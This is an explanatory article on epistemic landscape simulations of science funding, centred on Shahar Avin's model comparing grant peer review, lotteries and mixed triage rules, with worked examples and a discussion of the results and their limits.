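# Epistemic landscape models of research funding, peer review and grant lotteries

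## What problem are these models meant to solve?

Epistemic landscape models are computer simulations of a field of research. Each point on a surface represents a possible project, with similar projects close together, and the height at that point represents the value of what the project would find. Simulated researchers move over the surface, and the modeller tracks what they discover. Philosophers of science built the first such models in the late 2000s to study how a community of scientists should divide its effort among competing ideas. In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, the philosopher Shahar Avin added a funding body to compare choosing projects by expert judgment with choosing them by lottery.

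The comparison matters because research funders turn most applicants away. In Avin's model, about one candidate in five wins a grant in a given year, which he considers close to the rate in many real schemes and well above the rate in some. Most of the other proposals never become research. Funders also have to decide before anyone has done the work, when nobody can know whether a project will find anything important. They want projects whose results turn out to matter, which Avin calls impact, but they can only choose by whether people predict that the results will matter, which he calls merit.

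Funders usually estimate merit through grant peer review, in which experts judge which proposals to fund before the work is done. *Selecting applications for funding* (Gillies 2014) describes the process. The funder sends each application to referees, probably two, who work in the field. A committee then reads the applications and the referees' reports and picks the winners. How well this works depends on how well experts can recognise valuable research in advance, and some of the most valuable research looked odd or plain wrong to experts at the time.

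### Significance, exploration and exploitation

Truth alone is a poor measure of what research achieves. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) follow the philosopher Philip Kitcher in arguing that true things are extremely easy to find, since every null result in every laboratory is one, and that scientists care about significant truths. Kitcher later tied significance to human wellbeing. Avin adopts that version, in which science aims at truths that will eventually make some meaningful contribution to people's lives. In his model, a project's significance is a single number, the value of its result if the project were completed now. The definition specifies "now" because the value can change. A second discovery of the same fact adds little, and a breakthrough can make neglected work elsewhere worth doing.

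In Avin's model, the number given to a project stands for a society's shared judgment of what the result would be worth. Avin does not claim that this value is objective. Weisberg and Muldoon likewise assume that the scientists working on a topic would judge significance in the same or nearly the same way. This is a strong assumption, because a field whose members disagree about what would count as success has no single landscape to search.

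Given some measure of significance, a research community must choose between exploitation (working further on ideas already known to be good) and exploration (trying unfamiliar ones). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) gives the example of a scientist looking for a better treatment for a disease. She can pursue the dominant hypothesis about its causes and hope it eventually yields more, or she can try a new idea that will probably fail but might lead to a much better cure.

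Scientists can explore too little or too much. Wu and O'Connor (2021), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, use peptic ulcers as an example of too little exploration. Early in the twentieth century, scientists disputed whether stomach acid or bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 an influential but flawed study persuaded the field that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and the acid theory prevailed until Warren and Marshall's 1983 work overturned it. Too much exploration is wasteful, and in medicine it can hurt people because some patients must receive the inferior treatment while doctors test it.

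Wu and O'Connor compare the problem to that of a gambler facing several slot machines with different, unknown rates of payment. The gambler learns about a machine only by playing it, and each play on a poor machine could have gone to a better one. Decision theorists have worked out good strategies for a lone gambler. In some of the simplest, the gambler plays the machine that has paid best so far, but with a small probability tries another. Research is harder because repeating a discovery adds little, whereas a slot machine keeps paying at the same rate however often it is played.

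### Polanyi and Gillies on the cost of mistakes

Avin starts from a disagreement about grant peer review that predates the models. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, divided scientific merit into three components. Plausibility is how well a piece of work fits what scientists currently believe. Scientific value combines accuracy, importance for the wider system of knowledge and the intrinsic interest of the subject. Originality is how much a result should surprise scientists. Plausibility and scientific value push researchers towards conformity, while originality rewards dissent, and Polanyi thought science needed this tension. As Avin reads him, the tension makes it difficult for funders to judge projects, because the more original a project is, the harder it is for anyone to say whether it is plausible.

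Where the components conflict, Polanyi sided with the discipline of the profession. He described a 1947 paper by Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, which reported that hydrogen atoms could pass surprisingly large amounts of energy to a metal wire. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault in the experiment but ignored it, and he thought they missed nothing by doing so. He held that grants, too, should follow scientific opinion. Each scientist understands only a small part of science but can judge neighboring fields, and these overlapping judgments form a common standard. Polanyi admitted that the standard sometimes fails and that scientists may then suppress original work of high merit for a time, but he wrote that "these risks have to be taken", since nothing else keeps out "cranks and dabblers". He added that grants that follow scientific opinion serve science best only to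 the extent that this opinion is the best available judge of merit and promise.

In *Why Research Assessment Exercises Are a Bad Thing* (2006), Donald Gillies, a philosopher of science at University College London, attacked a British scheme in which panels of academics graded university research and the grades influenced how public money was distributed. He distinguished two kinds of error. A funder makes a Type I error by withdrawing money from research that would have produced excellent results, and a Type II error by continuing to fund research that never produces any. Suppose four research programmes address one problem and only the third can solve it. If the funder cancels the third, the problem stays unsolved and the money spent on the other three is wasted too. If it keeps all four and adds a hopeless fifth, it loses only the cost of the fifth.

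Gillies's most striking case is Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at the Vienna Maternity Hospital in the 1840s. Between 1841 and 1846, 9.92 per cent of mothers died in the clinic where medical students trained, often coming straight from dissecting corpses, against 3.88 per cent in the clinic for midwives. Semmelweis made everyone disinfect their hands, and by 1848 the death rate in the students' clinic had fallen to 1.27 per cent. Most of the medical profession still rejected his theory, and hospital infections went on killing patients for decades. Gillies developed the argument in a 2008 book, which compared research assessment to a machine that sorts clear diamonds from flawed ones and mistakenly throws out the pink ones, which are the most valuable. The book did not propose a lottery, but according to a news report on it, *Call to scrap peer review in hunt for brilliant ideas* (Corbyn 2008),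 Gillies wanted universities to give teaching more credit in promotions and wanted research money to be divided more equally among institutions.

He says he did not think of random choice until 2012. In the scheme he published two years later, an administrator checks that each application falls within the field and that the applicants are trained to do research in it. The funder then chooses at random among the applications that pass, for example by rolling a die if there are six. The check on training is his answer to Polanyi's worry about cranks, since it screens applicants for competence without judging whether their ideas are plausible.

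Gillies argues that experts would choose proposals less well than random selection would. Researchers tend to believe that their own approach is the best one, which he calls "researcher narcissism" and admits to sharing. They chose the approach for reasons, they spend their time with others who chose it, and their careers depend on its success. A referee will therefore tend to favour proposals that resemble the referee's own work. Since few referees follow a minority approach, proposals for minority approaches will mostly meet unsympathetic readers, even if no referee bears them any ill will. Applicants notice this and propose mainstream projects that they believe in less. Reviewing also makes research more expensive. If it takes up a tenth of researchers' time, each hour of actual research costs about 11 per cent more.

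The historical evidence is weaker than the argument about incentives. Gillies's main modern example is Harald zur Hausen, who won a Nobel prize in 2008 for showing that a papilloma virus causes cervical cancer. In 1972, when most of the field suspected a herpes virus, he criticised that view at a conference and the audience listened in stony silence. But zur Hausen's university paid for his research, so no grant panel turned it down. Gillies infers, reasonably, that one would have. A more serious problem is that anyone who picks cases from the history of science already knows how they ended, and Gillies himself grants that most people who reject a field's accepted view are cranks.

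Suppose an unorthodox project has probability p of succeeding, would be worth V if it did, and would displace a conventional project with an average value of v. Funding the unorthodox project is better on average if pV is greater than v. If one such project in fifty succeeds, a success has to be worth more than fifty conventional projects. Semmelweis and zur Hausen are good evidence that V can be enormous, but they are almost no evidence about p, because nobody wrote the history of the unorthodox projects that failed.

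A fair draw also does not fully achieve Gillies's aim, which is for funders to make sure, as far as possible, that every approach gets some support. If nine in ten of the competent applications follow the majority approach, on average nine in ten of the grants will too. A draw removes the referees' bias, but it can only spread money over the ideas that people submit. His aim therefore depends largely on his prediction that applicants will become bolder once they have no referees to please.

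### A map of possible projects

Each finished project changes what is left to find and what reviewers know, so p and V change too. These changes are hard to work out through verbal argument, which is one reason to build a model.

The idea of an epistemic landscape comes from biology. In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured the possible genetic make-ups of an organism as points on a landscape, with height representing fitness. Weisberg and Muldoon applied this picture to science. Their landscape covers one topic, about as broad as the subject of a specialised conference. Each point is an approach to that topic: a research question and the instruments, methods of analysis and background theories used to study it. In research on HIV drugs, for instance, moving east might mean changing the drug, and moving north might mean changing the treatment cycle. Height represents the significance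 of what the approach would reveal.

Researchers in these models are like walkers in foggy hill country. They know the height of the ground where they stand and of the places that others have visited and reported on. Exploitation means walking uphill from known ground, which reliably leads to a summit, though it may be the top of a small hill with a far higher one hidden a few miles away. Exploration means setting out across the fog, mostly over flat ground.

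The map has only two dimensions, but real projects differ in many more ways, as Weisberg and Muldoon acknowledge. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, also doubt whether distances on such a map mean anything, since it is unclear how to measure whether a change of instrument takes a scientist further than a change of theory. This doubt matters most for Avin's model, because its reviewers can judge only projects that lie near familiar ones.

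Weisberg and Muldoon put simulated scientists on a grid of 101 by 101 squares with two hills. "Followers" preferred approaches that others had already tried, and "mavericks" avoided them. After 1,000 rounds, 400 followers had visited 17 per cent of the significant squares, while 400 mavericks reached 90 per cent in 200 rounds. Adding a few mavericks to a crowd of followers seemed to make the followers more productive. Alexander and colleagues later found errors in the code for two of the three search rules, including the one for followers. On flat ground, most followers had been stepping back and forth between two squares. With the rule corrected, mavericks no longer helped followers. *The epistemic division of labor revisited* (Thoma, 2015) traces another result, that a community does best if everyone explores, to implausible modelling choices. Thoma's own model did show a benefit from mixing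 the two types. *Argumentative Landscapes* (Aydinonat, Reijula and Ylikoski, 2020) reports that a corrected version of the original model also showed this benefit when exploring carried a small penalty. Later models thus give some support to the idea that a field gains from having both kinds of scientist, but the original simulation is not good evidence for it.

### Who chooses the projects?

Avin has a different objection to this literature. He draws four pieces of advice from the earlier models: divide credit equally among contributors, give credit for a breakthrough only to those who made it first, limit contact between research groups, and reward mavericks extra. All four rest on the assumption that scientists decide what research happens, each responding to incentives and to what colleagues are doing. Avin calls this a "pernicious shared assumption" and thinks it is at best partly true.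 Academic scientists do shape their own proposals, though they trade off what interests them against what might win a grant, and they are fairly free once they have the money, until it runs out. But a funder decides which proposals to support and rejects most of them, and a maverick who is turned down can't do the research, however large the reward for a discovery would have been.

Work on the slot-machine problem had already hinted at this. Wu and O'Connor cite a model in which individual scientists explore less than their community needs, because each would rather leave the burden of exploring to others. Its creators concluded that funding bodies might supply the missing exploration. Funders can do that only if they select unfamiliar projects, and Polanyi and Gillies disagree about whether they should. Avin therefore kept the landscape, had his simulated scientists move around it in a deliberately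 simple way, and varied the rule a central funder uses to decide who can work on it.

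## How does Avin's model of a research funder work?

Avin's model, published online in November 2017, keeps Weisberg and Muldoon's map of possible projects but changes most of the rules. In their simulation, research cost nothing, every scientist could move at every turn, and a point on the map kept its value however many people had visited it. In Avin's, scientists need a grant to work, each project takes years, and finished projects change the value of others.

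Each run simulates 50 years, with one year per turn. At the end Avin adds up the significance of all the completed projects and compares the totals under different funding rules. Weisberg and Muldoon had measured progress by the share of significant squares that anyone had visited, so a minor result counted as much as a great one.

### Building the surface

The program begins each run with a flat grid. It picks a point at random, draws a random height and two random widths (one for each direction), and adds a hill shaped like a bell curve, or Gaussian. A hill of height H centred on the point (a, b), with widths s and t, adds this amount to the significance of the project at (x, y):

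H × exp[−(x − a)²/(2s²) − (y − b)²/(2t²)]

Each hill adds its full height at its centre, where the exponent is zero, and progressively less further out. Where hills overlap, the program adds their heights. After placing all the hills, it scales the surface so that the highest point reaches a chosen maximum.

Avin used one hill for every 100 points on the grid and one researcher for every 200. A grid of 100 by 100 therefore has 100 hills and 50 researchers, while Weisberg and Muldoon's original, which was roughly the same size, had only two hills. Researchers in Avin's model are rarely far from a slope, though it may lead to a low summit. Because the hills fall in different places each time, Avin averaged five runs for each funding rule in his main comparisons.

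In the published version, he also kept the density of hills and researchers the same on grids of every size. In *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, a draft he posted in 2016, the number of researchers was the size of the landscape raised to the power of three quarters. Larger landscapes therefore had fewer researchers per project, which made it hard to tell whether size or sparseness caused a difference in results.

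### Working on a grant

The program starts by placing the researchers at random points on the landscape and giving each a countdown of two to seven years. Each researcher stays on the same point until the countdown reaches zero. The project then succeeds, and the program adds the project's significance at that moment to the field's total. Next, the researcher looks at the eight adjoining points and applies for a grant to work on the highest.

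Every project in the model succeeds, so in the terms used earlier for unorthodox projects, p is always 1 and only V varies. A project that would fail in real life appears as a point with little or no height.

Scientists in earlier models had cleverer ways to search. Avin kept the search simple to isolate the funder's effect, but he also thinks that moving one step at a time is fairly realistic. Researchers in his model spend years on each point, and neighbouring points represent quite different projects, so moving several steps at once would mean replacing much of a laboratory's equipment and many of its habits.

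### What the reviewers can judge

At first nobody can judge the value of any project. Each time a researcher starts work on a point, the surrounding area becomes permanently visible to the funder. This area is a circle with a radius of two and a half steps, which contains 21 points, including the project itself. Reviewers know the exact significance of every project in the visible areas and nothing about the projects outside them.

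With one researcher for every 200 points, reviewers can judge about a tenth of the surface at the start, whatever its size. The funder's choices then affect how quickly that share grows and which proposals reviewers can judge the following year. A researcher who wins a second grant and moves one step reveals only five or seven new points, because the new circle mostly overlaps the old one, while a newcomer who starts far from all earlier work reveals 21.

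The vision range of two steps is one of the most important choices in the model, and Avin tried to base it on evidence. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with a grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals, out of 150, without knowing who had written them. Among fairly conventional proposals, a little more novelty went with higher scores, but very novel proposals scored lower. Avin reads the data as showing a steep fall in scores once more than 70 per cent of the terms describing a proposal are new to the literature.

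Avin then reasons that researchers who know what reviewers like will propose projects that share 50 to 70 per cent of their content with their previous work. If that is what one step means, projects two steps apart share roughly 25 to 50 per cent. For three steps Avin gives 6 to 25 per cent, which would be too little for reviewers to fund. But cubing his one-step figures gives about 13 to 34 per cent, and a proposal that shared 34 per cent would be 66 per cent new, still below the 70 per cent cut-off for novelty. A range of three steps therefore fits the evidence almost as well as two. The 2016 draft used an even shorter range, and reviewers could judge only the eight points next to a project.

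A low score in the experiment does not prove that the reviewer misjudged the work, and Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average. The way Avin builds the surface rules this out at the start of a run, because hills are as likely to appear in unfamiliar places as in familiar ones.

Avin calls the sharp edge of the visible area simplistic. In a more realistic model, reviewers' estimates would become gradually less accurate with distance, and more prejudiced against novelty. He left this for later work because the computer would have to track estimated values as well as real ones.

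### The yearly funding round

Each year's competition has four steps:

1. The researchers whose grants have just ended enter a pool of candidates, each with a proposal for the best adjoining point.
2. Newcomers join them until the pool is as large as the field's original population. Each newcomer proposes a project at a random point.
3. The funder chooses winners, awarding as many grants as have just ended.
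4. The winners start work, and everyone else leaves the model for good.

The number of active researchers therefore never changes. It also follows that the success rate depends on the length of the grants. If there are N researchers and the average grant lasts L years, about N/L grants end each year and N candidates compete for them, so one candidate in L succeeds. Avin gives an average of five years and a success rate of 20 per cent. (Whole years drawn evenly between two and seven would average 4.5, which gives 22 per cent.)

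Avin compared this rate with figures from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. NIH grants have since become much harder to win. *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (NIH, 2026) reports that the agency funded 21.3 per cent of applications for research project grants in 2023, 18.5 per cent in 2024 and 13.0 per cent in 2025. Matching the 2025 rate in the model with five-year grants would require a pool about one and a half times as large as the population of researchers.

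### The five rules

The funding rules differ only in how the funder chooses from the pool.

Under *best*, the funder knows the true significance of every proposal and funds those with the highest. No real funder could do this, but Avin includes it as an ideal to compare the others against. It is still not the best possible strategy, because the funder considers only what each project would be worth today and ignores that two researchers on the same hill may reduce the value of each other's results.

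Under *best_visible*, the funder rejects every proposal outside the visible area and supports the highest of the rest. Avin uses this rule to represent grant peer review. It idealizes reviewers by assuming that they never misjudge a familiar project and that they have pooled everything past and present researchers know. It is also harsher than real peer review, because an unfamiliar proposal has no chance. The funder always has enough familiar proposals to support, because researchers seeking another grant have moved only one step and are therefore still in view, and there are exactly as many of them as there are grants to award.

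Under *lotto*, every candidate has the same chance of being funded, wherever the project lies on the landscape and whether or not the candidate has held a grant before. Avin uses it as a benchmark and as an idealised version of proposals such as Gillies's, although Gillies would first check that applicants had the right training.

*Triage* combines these two methods. The funder awards half the grants to the highest proposals in the visible area and draws the other half by lot from the proposals outside it.

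Finally, under *oldboys*, the original researchers keep their funding for all 50 years and nobody else enters. Avin included it as the most conservative option, and it resembles earlier models, in which the same scientists stayed on the map throughout.

Suppose ten grants end on the 100 by 100 grid while reviewers can still judge only a tenth of it. The pool holds ten established researchers and 40 newcomers. About four of the newcomers will happen to propose projects that reviewers can judge, which makes 14 visible candidates and 36 invisible ones. Under *best_visible*, the 14 visible candidates compete for all ten grants, so most of them win. Under *triage*, they compete for five, and the 36 invisible candidates enter a lottery for the other five. Under *lotto*, about seven of the ten grants go to invisible candidates.

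So at this stage, a pure lottery gives more money to work outside the visible area than *triage* does. As the visible area grows, the difference shrinks and can reverse, because fewer newcomers land outside it while *triage* still reserves half the grants for those who do.

None of the rules accounts for how long a project will take. Under *best* or *best_visible*, a project worth 6 that needs seven years beats one worth 5 that needs two, although the shorter project would free its grant for other work much sooner.

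### How discoveries change the surface

If the surface never changed, a researcher who kept winning grants would climb to the nearest peak and collect the same value there repeatedly. Avin prevents this with three merit dynamics.

He calls the first "winner takes it all". Whenever a researcher finishes a project, however minor, the significance of that point, and only that point, falls to zero. If two researchers are working on the same point, the first to finish collects its full value and the second collects nothing.

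The other two dynamics occur only after a major discovery, which is a completed project worth more than 0.7 of the highest value on the surface. Under "reduced novelty", a major discovery lowers the significance of the projects around it. Avin takes this idea from Polanyi's account of originality, in which similar results no longer surprise anyone after a breakthrough. A project can therefore lose much of its value after the funder has approved it.

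Under "new avenues", a major discovery creates a new hill of random shape at a random place. Avin's example comes from the history of DNA. In 1944 Oswald Avery showed that DNA carries hereditary information in bacteria, but many biologists hesitated to accept this, partly because they thought DNA was too simple and repetitive. Erwin Chargaff then found that the proportions of DNA's components differ between species. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase published another experiment pointing to DNA. It had far more influence than Avery's, and the search for DNA's structure became more important too.

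The example shows well that one discovery can raise the value of other work, but it is weaker support for placing the new hill at random. Chargaff's result mattered for research on the same molecule, and a well-informed reviewer might have noticed the connection. Reviewers in the model can't do this, because the new hill's location is unrelated to the discovery. On a large surface the hill will usually appear where they cannot judge it, which puts *best_visible* at a disadvantage.

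### One funding round by hand

An invented example shows how the rules differ. Two grants have ended, so the funder has two to award, and six people apply. Three propose familiar projects, worth 6, 5 and 2. The other three propose unfamiliar projects, worth 9, 1 and 1, but reviewers can't tell which one is worth 9. The applicants with the projects worth 5 and 2 are the researchers whose grants have just ended.

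Under *best*, the funder supports the projects worth 9 and 6, for a total of 15. Under *best_visible*, it supports those worth 6 and 5, for a total of 11. Under *triage*, it supports the project worth 6 and draws one of the three unfamiliar projects at random. These are worth 3.67 on average, so the expected total is 9.67. Under *lotto*, the candidates are worth 4 on average, so the expected total from two grants is 8. Under *oldboys*, the established researchers' projects are worth 5 and 2, for a total of 7.

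Peer review does better than either use of chance, even though the most valuable project is hidden from reviewers. With *triage*, the funder gives up a project certain to be worth 5 for a one-in-three chance of one worth 9, and otherwise gets one worth 1. Triage would do better on average within the round only if the hidden project were worth more than 13, because only then would the three unfamiliar projects average more than 5. This is the earlier comparison between pV and v, except that the unfamiliar project displaces the weakest project that reviewers would have funded, which may be worth less than their average choice.

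Reviewers have an advantage at the start of Avin's simulations. The part of the landscape they can judge is, on average, as high as the rest, so if they pick the highest proposals there, they should do at least as well as a random draw from the whole pool. A lottery can overtake them only in later rounds, after research has changed the landscape and what reviewers know about it.

### The second round

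Suppose that the winners finish their projects at the same time and that, for now, only the first dynamic operates, so each finished project's value falls to zero. The researchers then apply to work on the best remaining point next to the project they finished. That point is worth 8 beside the project that was worth 9, 3 beside those worth 6 and 5, 2 beside the one worth 2, and 1 beside each one worth 1.

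Four newcomers also apply, and they are the same four under every rule except *oldboys*. One proposes a familiar project worth 2. Another proposes a project worth 7 that lies two steps from the 9. The last two propose projects worth 1 in remote parts of the landscape.

Under *best_visible*, the funder has used up the best projects its reviewers knew about, so it now chooses two projects worth 3 each, for a total of 6. The project worth 7 is still not visible because nobody has worked near it.

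Under *triage*, the result depends on the first draw. One time in three, the funder drew the project worth 9. Its reviewers can now judge the surrounding area, so they choose the project worth 8, and the lottery adds one of the remote projects worth 1, for a total of 9. In the other two cases, the first draw produced a project worth 1 and revealed nothing useful. Reviewers then choose a project worth 3, and the lottery among the unfamiliar projects, worth 7, 1 and 1, adds 3 on average, for an average total of 6. Over the three cases, *triage* averages 7.

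| Rule | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *best* | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| *best_visible* | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| *triage* (average) | 9.67 | 7 | 16.67 |
| *lotto* (average) | 8 | 5.67 | 13.67 |
| *oldboys* | 7 | 5 | 12 |

*Triage* is now ahead of peer review in the second round, though still slightly behind overall. It leads in that round entirely because of the one case in three in which the lottery found the 9. In that case, the projects worth 8 and 7 are both visible, but *triage* supports only the 8, because reviewers control just one grant and visible projects can't enter the lottery. A funder that switched to *best_visible* at this point would support both and get 15, so exploration is worth most when someone then exploits what it finds.

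The numbers were chosen to make these effects visible, and other numbers would give a different result. If the best points next to the finished projects worth 6 and 5 had each been worth 5 instead of 3, peer review would have kept its lead in the second round, with 10 compared to an average of 8.33 for *triage*.

The other two dynamics complicate this comparison. If the highest point on the surface is worth 10, a major discovery is one worth more than 7, so the project worth 9 qualifies. Suppose this discovery halves the value of the projects nearby, so that the 8 becomes 4 and the 7 becomes 3.5. A funder whose first draw found the 9 now gets 5 in the second round instead of 9. The average for *triage* falls to 5.67, just below peer review.

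But the discovery also creates a new hill. If reviewers can judge a tenth of the surface, they will be unable to judge the centre of that hill nine times in ten. Under *lotto* or *triage*, a newcomer who proposes a project there has some chance of a grant straight away. Under *best_visible*, nobody can start work there until funded researchers have come close enough for reviewers to judge it.

### What the model leaves out

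In the model, all researchers are equally able, and a given project contributes the same amount whoever finishes it. Avin defends this simplification as a way to represent funders that choose projects rather than people, and says his results do not extend to funders that prefer to back people, such as the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. The simplification leaves out one of the better reasons for trusting reviewers, which is that they might recognise a good scientist even when they cannot judge an unfamiliar idea. It also leaves out some benefits of steady funding. Avin mentions practical knowledge built up over time, reusable equipment, and careers secure enough to attract researchers.

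Researchers also share nothing and cannot change course until their grants end. Avin wanted to see how a funder could affect a field without direct contact between scientists. A real scientist who learned that a rival had just made the same discovery would probably turn to another question, but a researcher in the model carries on for years and contributes nothing. This probably exaggerates the harm from crowding, which is likely to be worst when reviewers send several people to the same promising hill.

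Limiting the map to two dimensions can have a similar effect. With more ways to vary a project, a researcher at the top of a low hill would be more likely to find a path to higher ground. Avin acknowledges that two-dimensional maps make it artificially hard to move between peaks, but argues that the problem is much smaller when newcomers can enter elsewhere on the map. By the same reasoning, the problem should be most serious under *oldboys*, where no newcomers enter.

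The model leaves out two of Gillies's arguments for random choice. Reviewing takes no time in the model, so a lottery can't free scientists to do more research. Applicants also don't become bolder when they no longer have to please referees, because newcomers propose projects from all over the landscape under every funding rule that admits them. Avin calls this random placement "likely an unrealistic simplification", since training and social networks affect what people propose. Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, objects that most newcomers train in existing laboratories. If real newcomers stay close to their teachers' work, a lottery will have far fewer unfamiliar projects to draw from than it has in the model.

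## What did Avin's simulations find, and why?

On large landscapes, a funder that chose projects by lottery accumulated more total significance than one that relied on reviewers. Avin ran six experiments, of which the first four compare the total significance each rule produced and the last two examine what happened to individual grants and researchers. Avin plots the totals in arbitrary units, so the results can be used to rank the rules but not to estimate how much a real funder would gain by switching. Avin also ran each rule only five times, so small differences between rules may be due to chance.

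### One merit dynamic, then all three

In the first experiment, Avin used only the "winner takes it all" dynamic, which reduces a finished project's value to zero and leaves its neighbours' values unchanged. He ran the rules on landscapes of several sizes. The ideal rule, *best*, came first by varying margins.

It leads because, with this dynamic alone, a project worth 9 when the funder approves it is still worth 9 when the researcher finishes, unless somebody else completes the same project first. Knowing what a proposal is worth today is therefore almost as good as knowing what it will be worth at the end of the grant.

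The second experiment added the other two dynamics, so that a major discovery lowered the value of nearby projects and created a new hill somewhere else. On large landscapes, *best* then lost its lead over *lotto*. The gap between them was no larger than the variation between runs, so a funder that knew the exact present value of every proposal did about as well as one that knew nothing. From both experiments, Avin concludes that the choice of rule has a significant effect, at least on landscapes of 100 by 100 and above.

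The likely reason is crowding. A funder that always picks the highest proposals tends to send several people to the same hill, and the first major discovery there reduces what the others will contribute when they finish. Avin suggested this mechanism in his 2016 draft, *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, to explain another unexpected result. On a small landscape, *best_visible* had done slightly worse than *oldboys*, the rule that keeps the original researchers and admits nobody else. Those researchers start in random places and stay spread out, while reviewers gather people around the most promising projects, where researchers risk being scooped. Applying this explanation to *best* is an inference, but like *best_visible*, that rule favours the highest ground and ignores where other researchers are working.

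Crowding hurts both *best* and *best_visible*, but *best_visible* falls so far behind on large landscapes because it also usually can't fund work on new hills. Most new hills appear outside the area its reviewers can judge, whereas *best* can fund work on one as soon as someone proposes it. So *lotto* beats *best_visible* largely because reviewers can judge only a limited area, but it catches up with *best* because values change during a grant.

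### How quickly does merit change?

Both explanations depend on discoveries changing the value of other work, and Avin's historical example is the discovery of DNA's structure. He used it in *Funding Science by Lottery*, his chapter in *Recent Developments in the Philosophy of Science* (2015), where he gives two reasons why a funder's ranking can go out of date. Knowledge of a field is incomplete until people have researched it, so today's best judgment may turn out to be wrong. The field can also change during the research, especially if people are intervening in it.

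The DNA case shows that a ranking can change in less time than two average grants take in Avin's model. When Avery published his result in 1944, a panel that thought DNA too repetitive to carry hereditary information had good reason to prefer research on proteins. Eight years later, after the Hershey–Chase experiment, the structure of DNA was one of the most important questions in biology.

This is an example of Avin's first reason. DNA had always carried genes, but experts changed their opinion of it. Height in the model represents a community's shared judgment, so the model doesn't separate a topic's actual importance from experts' opinion of it. That distinction matters here because the biologists who doubted Avery were wrong about a molecule that chemists had studied for decades, and the model's reviewers never make that kind of mistake. The DNA case therefore illustrates the risk of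 experts misjudging a familiar subject as much as the risk of their missing new ideas that appear outside their view.

One famous case also can't show how often such reversals happen. Avin acknowledges that his dynamics favour exploration, since they lower value near past successes and raise it in places that may be far away, and he calls for research on how often these changes occur and how large they are. In *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds*, Avin (2018) suggests that over short periods a project is more likely to lose value than to gain it, because a field uses up its familiar ideas until a rare breakthrough renews them. In the simulations, every major discovery produces a new hill. If real breakthroughs open new lines of research less reliably, there will be fewer hidden opportunities for a lottery to find.

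### Does size matter, or sparseness?

Avin says landscape size determines whether a lottery is worth using. The evidence was clearest in the 2016 draft, which compared a landscape of 50 by 50 with one of 500 by 500. On the small landscape, *lotto* finished slightly behind *best_visible* and *oldboys* because it could not use information from past research, but on the large one it finished far ahead of both.

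But researchers were also sparser on the large landscape. If size means the number of points, the draft's formula (size to the power of three quarters) gives about 354 researchers on the small landscape, or one for every seven projects, and about 11,180 on the large one, or one for every 22. With researchers scattered at random and the draft's shorter vision range, reviewers would at first have seen about 72 per cent of the small landscape and 33 per cent of the large one. The draft explains that the lottery succeeded because a new hill on a large landscape is more likely to appear out of sight. These figures support that explanation, but the likelihood is greater because the researchers were spread more thinly.

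The published version keeps density fixed, so a new hill is about as likely to be hidden on a small landscape as on a large one. Avin still writes that exploration matters more when the landscape is larger relative to the community, but in these experiments that ratio is the same on every grid. To a first approximation, a 200 by 200 landscape is four 100 by 100 landscapes side by side.

The set-up suggests two explanations for why the rules differ more on larger landscapes, though Avin tests neither. The first is that he compares totals, which grow with the number of researchers. If *lotto* has the same lead per grant on every landscape, its total lead on a 200 by 200 landscape will be four times its lead on a 100 by 100 one. The second is that chance matters more on small landscapes. A 50 by 50 grid has only 12 or 13 researchers and two or three grants a year, so one lucky hill can noticeably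 shift an average of five runs. Either explanation would produce the pattern Avin reports even if a lottery were no better suited to large fields than to small ones.

Avin argues that real fields are large enough for his results to apply. A 100 by 100 landscape represents 10,000 distinct proposals on one topic. That is too many for a narrow speciality, but he thinks it is, if anything, too few for the work a single NIH review panel might consider, such as the search for new cancer therapies. He may well be right, but the number of researchers also matters. If 1,000 people were working on those 10,000 projects instead of 50, reviewers with the same vision range would start with almost 90 per cent of the landscape in view, and a lottery would have few unseen projects left to explore. Avin gives no evidence for his ratio of one researcher per 200 projects. A funder who wanted to apply his results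 would need some idea of how much of the field lies close to existing work, which is harder to estimate than the number of conceivable proposals.

### Adding reviewers to the lottery

A pure lottery ignores reviewers' judgments even when they are right, which seems wasteful. In his third experiment, Avin therefore added *triage*, which splits the grants between reviewers and a lottery. He ran the experiment both with one dynamic and with all three.

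With all three dynamics on large landscapes, *triage* also came close to *best*, but it did not clearly beat the pure lottery. Avin describes *best*, *lotto* and *triage* as similar within the variation between runs. This is a little surprising, because he introduced *triage* to avoid the lottery's waste. The reviewed half of the grants may bring back some of the crowding, which would offset the benefit of better information.

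The lottery half also helps the reviewers because its winners expand the visible area, by about 1 per cent of the surface each year at the start of a run.

Avin sees something like *triage* in agencies that distribute most of their money through ordinary peer review and set some aside for high-risk research. Many of these agencies also use reviewers to allocate the high-risk money, but give them different instructions. In the model, this would achieve nothing, because reviewers have no information about distant projects, whatever their instructions.

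### How far would reviewers have to see?

Avin's fourth experiment tested how much the results depend on short-sighted reviewers. He used a 150 by 150 landscape with about 112 researchers, switched on all three dynamics and increased the vision range. The second and third columns of the table follow from his rules, assuming that researchers start in random places and that the edges of the landscape have no effect.

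| Vision range | Projects visible around each researcher | Share of landscape visible at the start | Avin's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 21 | 10% | *lotto* and *triage* beat *best_visible* |
| 3 steps | 37 | 17% | *lotto* and *triage* beat *best_visible* |
| 4 steps | 69 | 29% | *triage* keeps an edge over *best_visible* |
| 5 steps | 97 | 38% | *triage* keeps an edge over *best_visible* |

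The case for a pure lottery weakens once reviewers can see beyond three steps, while the case for a mixed rule holds over a wider range of vision. This makes sense because *triage* also benefits when reviewers see further. Even at five steps, more than half of the landscape is out of view at first.

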